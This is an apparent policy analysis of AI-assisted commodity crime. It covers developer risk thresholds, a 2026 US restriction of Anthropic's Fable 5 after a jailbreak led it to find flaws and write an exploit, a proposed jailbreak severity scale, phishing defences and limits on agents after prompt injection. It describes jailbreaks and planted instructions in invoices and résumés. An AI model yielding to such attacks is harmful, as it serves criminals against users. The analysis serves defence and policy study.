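Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrower scope for future US rules, which would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would spare start-ups the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a large model from a developer below both financial thresholds, however capable the model was.

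Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The Commission could use this power to cover an unusually capable small model, but probably not one whose only dangerous skill is writing ordinary scam emails, since hundreds of other models can do the same.

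### Sexual images and cloned voices

Some harmful uses of AI do not need a language model. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of classmates, colleagues and celebrities without their consent, and fraudsters use voice-cloning software to impersonate relatives on the phone. Older open-weight tools are enough for both. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, runs on a home computer, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

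A fake image needs only to be convincing enough to humiliate or blackmail someone, and a cloned voice needs only to fool a worried parent over the phone. This suggests that better tools would make these kinds of abuse only slightly more effective, although confirming that would require comparing old and new tools on the same task. The amount of abuse can still grow as the tools become cheaper and easier to use.

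Neither OpenAI's three tracked areas nor Anthropic's four thresholds cover this abuse. Meta's fraud trigger might apply to a cloned voice used in a long scam, but not to a fake sexual image. In its template, METR asks developers to consider a wider range of harms, including harm to fundamental rights. But it requires them to cover only four risks, and it selects others partly by whether they stem from a model's advanced capabilities, which an image generator from 2022 no longer has.

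Lowering the thresholds for hacking or biology would not fix this omission, because those tests don't measure how well a model makes realistic images. A threshold for realistic images would not reduce the abuse much either if the tools already in circulation are good enough to carry it out.

### The case for leaving out common crime

Developers designed their capability thresholds for severe risks, which is a good answer to the complaint that the thresholds ignore everyday crime. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safety measures deal with lesser harms. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than cover every obligation the company has.

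One argument for this choice is that society can learn from common crimes but may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. Banks see fraud every day, adjust their filters and sometimes recover the money. AI companies can study misuse and ban the accounts responsible. An engineered pandemic or a long failure of the power grid could kill thousands of people before anyone had learned how to respond, so it makes sense to set strict rules for such harms in advance. This is also the reason for OpenAI's condition that a harm be immediate or impossible to put right.

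Another argument against a threshold for phishing is that withholding a new model would burden legitimate users and prevent very little crime, since criminals have free models that write phishing emails almost as well. Such a threshold would also have caught nearly every capable chatbot since 2023, so it wouldn't help developers identify which models need special care.

Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that its blocks on cyber work interfere with some legitimate secure programming, and it created its verification programme partly because defenders need the most capable models. Equally strict blocks on persuasive emails would affect marketing, fundraising and office work, since a phishing email is often an ordinary message with a deceptive link.

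California's SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic with the same figures. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but a phishing campaign that steals $500,000 still falls far below them.

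The argument about scope answers the charge that developers have overlooked commodity attacks, but it does not show that other measures control those attacks. A usage policy binds only a company's own customers, and criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no account for the company to suspend. Neither the threshold nor the usage policy has much effect on the best-documented saturated attacks, so a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

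Whether society can learn from small incidents also depends on how a developer releases its model. According to the forum critique of OpenAI's framework, people will likely notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model this way, because thousands of people may have copies by the time investigators notice a pattern of fraud.

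### Small gains for many attackers

One objection to the argument from scope is that the small harms of common crime can add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum raises this as an open question about "cumulative" uplift, in which many novices each gain a little and together overwhelm defenders.

Suppose a new model helps one criminal shut down a major port, at a cost of $1.5 billion. Another model helps 100,000 fraudsters take an extra $15,000 each in a year, also $1.5 billion in total. California's definition could cover the port attack but would not cover the fraud, because no single incident comes close to $1 billion. A company that asked only how much its model helps one attacker would also exclude the fraud, since $15,000 is far below any definition of severe harm.

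An uplift study could also miss the danger. If the model raised a scam's success rate from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, a trial would need about 43,000 people per group (by the formula in the previous section) to detect the change reliably. Across 100 million attempts, the same change would produce 200,000 more victims.

The wording of some companies' thresholds already allows for totals of this kind. Meta's trigger refers to widespread economic damage, Google DeepMind's to expected harm, and OpenAI's description of the High risk to the volume of attacks. Neither the wordings the Forum quotes nor OpenAI's own text specifies how many attackers to assume or over what period to add up the losses. Without those numbers, two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results put a model over the threshold.

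A laboratory can measure how well a model writes a scam, but not how many criminals will adopt it, how many of them would have used another tool, or how often they will target the same victims. In the fraud example, the total is $1.5 billion only if all 100,000 people use the model and none could have made the extra money without it. If 95 percent of them would have made just as much with a free model, the new model accounts for $75 million.

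This dependence on other tools also creates a problem when many developers release similar models. Each developer can correctly argue that its own model adds little harm, while the total harm from all of them keeps growing. Both companies' policies allow for this reasoning about severe risks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on that comparison, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

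Neither procedure applies to common fraud, because fraud falls outside both companies' thresholds. A developer could still borrow Anthropic's distinction and report two estimates: the total yearly losses from a type of attack that its model can assist, and the part of those losses that would disappear if the model were unavailable. For generic phishing, the total might be large and the part that depends on the model close to zero, in which case a release threshold would be the wrong tool. Both could be large for fraud that depends on long conversations, or for ransomware attacks that require skill inside a network, and a threshold for cumulative harm would be most useful in those cases.

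## What happened when the United States restricted a model over a reproducible finding?

Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer on 12 June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The order followed a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, and Anthropic proposed a severity scale on which a finding scores zero if existing tools can match it.

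### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

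Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

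The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

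The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive the model's replies but never the model itself, and that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

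### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, described the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard. The statement did not mention the exploit.

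Anthropic disclosed the exploit on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), along with its own test results. Weaker models also found the flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, never gained any control over the browser engine in ExploitBench, so this exploit was probably much easier to build than the ones tested there.

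These results are good evidence that Amazon's report did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms each raised. Those details matter because small models can often recognise a flaw when someone shows them the relevant code, but are less reliable at finding it unaided.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that defenders need this kind of help from AI.

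### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what intelligence work the models would make possible, as Harvard Law Review notes. The letter also applied to nearly all foreigners, although the rule it cited covers only a defined set of countries.

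David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

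In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reported the hearing but gives no findings from the evaluation, so its article does little to show whether the risk justified the order.

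Much of the dispute arose because Anthropic judged what Amazon's jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about what a later jailbreak might produce. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, because it has no Mythos-level abilities for a better jailbreak to unlock.

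The government's concern was reasonable, but Amazon's finding was weak evidence for it. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, researchers would expect to find one in Fable 5 even if nobody could find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak before the release without finding one.

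### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

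By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to warn it promptly about significant jailbreaks. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the case for the original order looks weaker.

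The new classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The change therefore did little to stop attackers from getting those results. It may still help if it makes Fable 5's more unusual abilities harder to use.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

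Anthropic argued that developers and governments needed an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

| Score | What it measures | Lowest when | Highest when |
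|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Existing tools do just as well | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to produce a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
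| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. The score falls if a model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right one.

The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The rater may then raise that level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, however, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Riegler and colleagues explain that capability gain is zero when a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. Amazon's finding would therefore be CJS-0 if Anthropic's test results are right.

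The zero rule has a good mathematical basis. Adding scores makes sense if each score is roughly a logarithm, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. A jailbreak with ten times the gain and ten times the breadth would then count as 100 times as serious. If the gain is zero, the product is also zero, but the sum of the scores could still be high. Without the rule, a jailbreak that is public, easy to use and broad would look dangerous even if it gave attackers nothing new.

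### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it on different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the capability gain is above zero and the rater goes on to score breadth, ease and discoverability. If the technique finds only this one flaw, its breadth is zero, but the rating continues. The rater could also raise the final level because Log4Shell was a new critical flaw in software that companies used widely.

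Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer. Attackers no longer need the model for this, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

The lower score is right for deciding whether to restrict the model, because blocking an answer that any scanner gives would protect almost nobody. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, which aim to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 help defenders find and fix it.

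But the score doesn't measure how dangerous the flaw itself remains, so reading CJS-0 as "harmless" would be a serious mistake. An unpatched server was just as vulnerable after Log4Shell became public as before, and many more attackers then knew what to look for.

### What a score of zero leaves out

The zero rule can miss an increase in the number of attacks. Suppose an existing tool checks a program for $100 and a jailbroken model does it for $5, and each finds a usable flaw in one program out of ten. With $10,000, an attacker could check 100 programs with the tool and find 10 flaws, or check 2,000 with the model and find 200. A rater comparing results program by program would see no gain.

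Anthropic's definition of breadth partly covers this problem because it mentions repeating an attack at scale, but a rater who gives a zero for capability gain stops before scoring breadth. Speed counts to some extent, since a jailbreak that greatly accelerates experts scores highly. The draft does not specify how much money a jailbreak would have to save to count as a gain, or whether a rater may use discretion to raise a finding's score after the rating has stopped at zero.

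This gap may not matter much for today's frontier models, which usually cost more to run than small ones. A criminal would rarely save money by jailbreaking an expensive model to do what a cheap one already does. The gap would matter more if a new model were cheaper and more reliable than existing tools.

The scale's moving baseline also hides gradual change, as it does in uplift studies. Once several models can write a certain kind of exploit, a jailbreak that gets another model to write it scores zero. To track the change, raters would need a second score that compares the jailbreak with the tools available in a fixed year.

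*CyberDualEval* (2026) instead uses a four-level Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how much work remains to turn a model's answer into a real attack, regardless of what other tools can do. The same working exploit should therefore get the same score before and after a flaw becomes public. The score tracks what models can do but doesn't show whether restricting one of them would help, so the two scales would be more useful together.

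Any single rating also leaves out information. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting cost and severity separately, along with how success changes as an attacker makes more requests. Two jailbreaks with the same CJS level could need very different responses if one took a single request and the other took thousands.

Much ordinary crime falls outside these safeguards. Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block phishing that delivers malware, but Anthropic lists fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber element as out of scope. A romance scam is therefore out of scope, however many victims it reaches. Phishing for passwords may be covered, because Anthropic lists credential theft among the high-risk uses it expects to block. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics, so Fable 5 may still not help with them.

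### Has anyone adopted the scale?

The CJS scale was still a proposal in autumn 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the proposal is a step towards a shared industry standard, but it does not commit any government to using one.

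Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that an independent body should run such a scale, because AI companies would otherwise be rating failures of their own products. In the June case, for example, Anthropic both ran the tests and proposed the rule under which Amazon's finding would score zero. The article suggests OWASP, a non-profit security organisation already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

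It also cites CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws, as a warning. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting them. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that gives more weight to circumstances. A jailbreak score has a similar weakness, because the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

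## What reduces attacks that need no frontier model?

The most reliable measures secure the target, so that an attack fails whichever model the attacker uses. Good evidence supports login keys that work only on the genuine website, while phishing training has had small and mixed effects. Account bans and most proposed regulations don't affect criminals who run small models on their own machines.

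If a gang can write phishing emails equally well with any of ten free models, withdrawing one model barely changes the number of attempts, the success rate or the loss per success. Defenders have to lower one of these in some other way.

### Teaching people not to click

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the organisation sent staff ten different simulated phishing emails. People in four of the five groups saw a training page when they clicked, while the control group saw only an error message.

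Averaged over the ten emails, training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, from just under 14 percent to about 12 percent. An attacker can raise the click rate by much more than that by changing the email's topic. In the control group, 1.6 percent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. Those who had finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished a static page, which suggests that the interactive exercise taught people something, and that the difference is not only due to careful people being more likely to finish.

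*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more positive results. The share of staff who fell for simulated phishing dropped from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, then averaged 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year. But changes over time are hard to interpret because some emails are much more tempting than others. If the San Diego study had sent the vacation email first and the Outlook email last, the click rate would have fallen from 31 to 1.6 percent among people with no training. The 2025 study used random allocation and a monthly model to reduce this problem, but according to the paper, they did not remove it.

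Training may even make people more likely to click. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of that gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

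Even successful training leaves an attacker with many victims. If training cuts the click rate from 14 to 12 percent in an organisation of 1,000 people, 120 people still click, and the attacker may need only one stolen account.

### Making the click harmless

A fake login page works because a password typed into it is still valid on the real site. The page can pass the password to the attacker, who enters it on the real site within seconds. If the real site then requires a one-time code, the fake page asks the victim for that too.

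A passkey or physical security key replaces the typed secret with a digital signature. When the user registers, the key creates two linked numbers, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a new challenge, and the key signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. The website checks the signature with the public number. As *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) explains, a signature made for a lookalike address is useless on the real site. The attacker therefore can't log in even if the victim clicks the link, trusts the page and types a password.

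In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet security company, received text messages that linked to a copy of the company's login page (Cloudflare, 2022). Three typed in their passwords. The attacker tried to log in with them but couldn't get past the security keys. This was only one incident, and Cloudflare sells related products, but the keys blocked the logins as they were designed to.

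Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, report that in a year-long Google study, login codes sent by text message blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks but only 76 percent of targeted ones. Prompts on the user's phone blocked 99 percent of bulk attacks and 90 percent of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. However, Thomas and Moscicki don't report how many such users there were, and people who choose keys may be unusually careful. Extra login checks also lock out legitimate users. In one experiment, 38 percent of people did not have their phone with them when Google asked them to use it.

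Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, can block over 99 percent of attacks on accounts. This statistic is more famous but less informative about phishing, because more than 97 percent of those attacks are attempts to guess passwords, according to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), which draws on the same year's Microsoft data. Multifactor authentication would still block 99 percent of attacks if it stopped all the guessing but only two thirds of the other attacks.

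Attackers have also found ways around login keys:

- **Stolen sessions.** Malware on the victim's computer can copy the token that keeps a user logged in. Virtualization Review reports that attackers get past multifactor authentication this way ten times as often as with fake login pages.
- **Device codes.** Some services let people sign in on a television or other device by typing a short code into a genuine website. An attacker can start such a login and persuade the victim to enter the code. WeLiveSecurity's *EvilTokens* (2026) describes a phishing kit that abuses Microsoft's genuine login process without a fake page or a stolen password.
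- **New keys.** Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who probably trick people into approving a passkey that belongs to the attacker. Microsoft (2026) reports calls and texts about passkeys that lead to device-code logins and changes to the victim's login methods.

Even where attack success has levelled off, a kit like EvilTokens can raise it for every attacker model at once. Organisations that adopt keys therefore also need to turn off device-code logins where nobody needs them and check carefully who is adding a new key.

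### Limiting what a break-in can reach

If an attacker gets in, the loss depends partly on what the stolen account can open. Limiting privileges gives each account only the access its owner's job requires. Network segmentation divides a network into parts, so an attacker who controls a receptionist's computer can't connect directly to the payroll server. Both measures can reduce the loss from each successful attack, even if phishing succeeds as often as before.

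The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) provides indirect evidence for limiting privileges. In 83 percent of the incidents where attackers gained greater rights on a system, they did so without exploiting a software flaw, often through excessive permissions, poor settings or stolen passwords, which patches would not have fixed. The figure does not measure how many of these incidents tighter permissions would have prevented. Czybik and colleagues recommend segmentation and limited privileges after their phishing experiment, but they tested neither.

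Patching more reliably stops attacks on the flaw it repairs, because the old exploit then fails for every attacker. Faster patching would help, since organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using.

None of these measures requires a frontier model. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, security experts recommend that companies concentrate on basics like these and, if they want AI help, start with existing, cheaper models. One expert adds that many medium-sized companies lack the resources to keep up, so cheap measures that work by default may protect more of them than expensive ones.

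### Restricting AI agents after they read untrusted text

Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes hijacking less likely but does not rule it out. A stricter defence uses the software around the model to limit what the agent can do once it has read outside content, and these limits hold even if planted instructions fool the model. For example, after an agent opens an email from a stranger, the software blocks the agent from sending messages to new addresses, deleting files or making payments unless the user approves.

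Restricting what an agent can do after it reads outside content also blocks useful work, such as paying an invoice or answering a customer. If 60 of an agent's 200 daily tasks require a blocked action, a complete ban would leave 30 percent of the work undone. If the user approved each action instead, at 20 seconds apiece, it would take 20 minutes a day, and someone who approves 60 requests a day may soon stop reading them.

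A developer can recover some of the lost usefulness by splitting the agent in two. One model reads the invoice but has no tools, and passes on only the date, the amount and the account number. Another model makes the payment without seeing the invoice. An instruction in the invoice to forward the user's email then could not reach the model with the tools. A false account number would still get through, so the software should also compare it with the account used for earlier payments to that supplier.

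Limiting an agent's actions doesn't help when the harm is in its answer. For example, a résumé can trick screening software into giving it a higher score without any use of tools. Goemans and colleagues propose access limits and unique identifiers for agents, among other things, but they do not measure how much useful work such limits would prevent.

### What providers can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban the people who send them. It can also look for patterns across accounts, as Anthropic did in its study of 832 banned accounts. A banned attacker has to open a new account or find another model.

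None of this works on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, because the developer never sees the requests. Monitoring can still make an attack less effective by pushing the attacker to a weaker model, but for a saturated attack the weaker model does just as well.

Criminals already build open-weight models into their tools. Security Point Break (2026) quotes a security specialist who says EvilTokens includes a fraud tool based on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The specialist says such tools will cut the time from stealing access to committing fraud "from hours to seconds". A provider could interfere only if the criminals run Llama on its service.

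Companies that supply other parts of the attack may have more control. In the Cloudflare case, the attacker registered the fake address less than 40 minutes before sending the texts. The hosting company took the page down about 37 minutes after the texts went out, but three people had already entered their passwords. Cloudflare then planned to restrict its employees' access to sites with addresses less than a day old. An attacker could get around this by registering addresses earlier, but that would give defenders more time to find them.

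### A duty for people who build scaffolds

Riegler and colleagues propose that whoever builds the scaffold around a model should have a duty to assess what the two can do together, arguing that responsibility should lie with whoever has control. In their experiment, handmade tools accounted for nearly everything a tiny model's pipeline achieved, and the model's developer had no control over those tools.

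EU law already applies this principle to other products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that uses a free software component must check it and take responsibility for the security of the finished product. The EU's AI rules fit scaffolds less well. Under guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original, and building a scaffold uses no training computation.

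The duty would cover evaluators, companies that build models into products, and people who test systems for buyers or with the owner's permission. Riegler and colleagues say it would not bind criminals. The duty is meant to make the figures used in decisions about AI more accurate.

Another of their experiments shows why jailbreak rates need to be measured accurately. Five copies of a model with 1.2 billion parameters worked together and tried to jailbreak two larger models, making 225 attacks on each. AI judges rated 61 percent of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40 percent of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read the responses the judges had counted as successes and found usable harmful content in 46 percent of all 225 attacks on GPT-4o but in none of those on Claude. A buyer who relied on the AI judges and rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30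 percent would have rejected both models.

Only one person made these judgements. Three automated graders using a published standard put Claude's rate between 2 and 12 percent, though all three rated it far safer than GPT-4o. Better assessments could therefore reduce attacks indirectly by helping buyers choose systems that are harder to abuse.

Defenders build scaffolds too, and they would bear most of the cost of a rule requiring assessments. Axios reports that AISLE, whose system combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Claude Mythos Preview found one. AISLE would probably have to assess its system, and so might a volunteer who publishes a free scanner, but a criminal gang would ignore the rule. Requiring a new assessment after every change would also be unworkable, because scaffolds change constantly,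 and AgentFlow even redesigns its own automatically. A duty limited to companies that sell security systems or publish claims about them would cost less and still help buyers, but it would do little to reduce crime.

### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues start from a similar observation about "non-model gains", their term for improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. An attacker might use more computation on each answer, build a better scaffold or give the model access to restricted data. Developers can't predict all of these gains before release, so the researchers propose several further layers of governance. The table applies each layer to a gang that runs its own small phishing model.

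| Layer | Who would have to act | Effect on the gang | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Makers of products that add greatly to a model's abilities | None, since the gang builds its own tools | Finding the few products that matter |
| Organisations | AI companies, through internal controls or licences | None | Paperwork, and an advantage for established firms |
| Agents | People who build and deploy agents | Indirect, if its targets use agents that are harder to hijack | Less useful agents |
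| Cloud services | Companies that rent out computers | Some, if the gang rents them | Privacy, expense and false alarms |
| Resilience | Governments, companies and other possible targets | Direct, whichever model the gang uses | Potential victims bear much of the cost |

Cloud monitoring comes closest to reaching criminals who run their own models, but a phishing campaign would be hard to spot. Czybik and colleagues produced their tailored emails with one graphics processor running for about 50 hours, which looks like ordinary use. Criminals could also buy a graphics processor and avoid cloud services.

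Monitoring might work better for attacks that need a lot of computation. Goemans and colleagues give the example of searching code for flaws, and suggest that a cloud company could investigate when unusually heavy use coincides with suspicious content. But defenders run the same searches, so Goemans's team would exempt verified customers with a legitimate purpose. This exemption would help established security companies more than independent researchers. The team also acknowledges that checking cloud customers' identities may conflict with privacy rules, and that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is feasible.

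Of the five layers, only resilience offers much protection against commodity attacks today. Critics could reasonably object that working on all five would spread effort too thinly. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments should prepare now instead of waiting for model-level rules to fail, which is a good argument for studying all five.

### Why model restrictions are still useful

Both proposals would supplement restrictions on models. Restrictions delay attackers at steps where capability matters, such as building a browser exploit. Riegler and colleagues add that a developer's own tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because somebody else may build a better scaffold. Limiting access is therefore a sensible precaution against abilities the developer has missed.

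They also consider the argument that restrictions stop typical attackers, who lack the expertise to build a good scaffold. They reply that policy targets governments and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that scaffolds spread once somebody publishes them. This reply is convincing for espionage but weaker for common crime, where the typical attacker matters most.

The invented attack chain from the section on harm shows how restrictions and login keys can work together. Entry succeeds 10 percent of the time with either model, but the frontier model is ten times as likely to complete the later step. Suppose login keys cut the success rate of entry to 1 percent.

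| Successful attacks per 10,000 attempts | Criminals have only the weak model | Criminals have the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Without login keys | 50 | 500 |
| With login keys | 5 | 50 |

Either measure alone cuts successful attacks from 500 to 50, and both together cut them to 5. The restriction stops working once an equally capable open-weight model appears, which AISI estimates takes four to seven months for cyber tasks. Successful attacks would then rise from 5 to 50 if organisations had adopted login keys by then, and from 50 to 500 if they had not.
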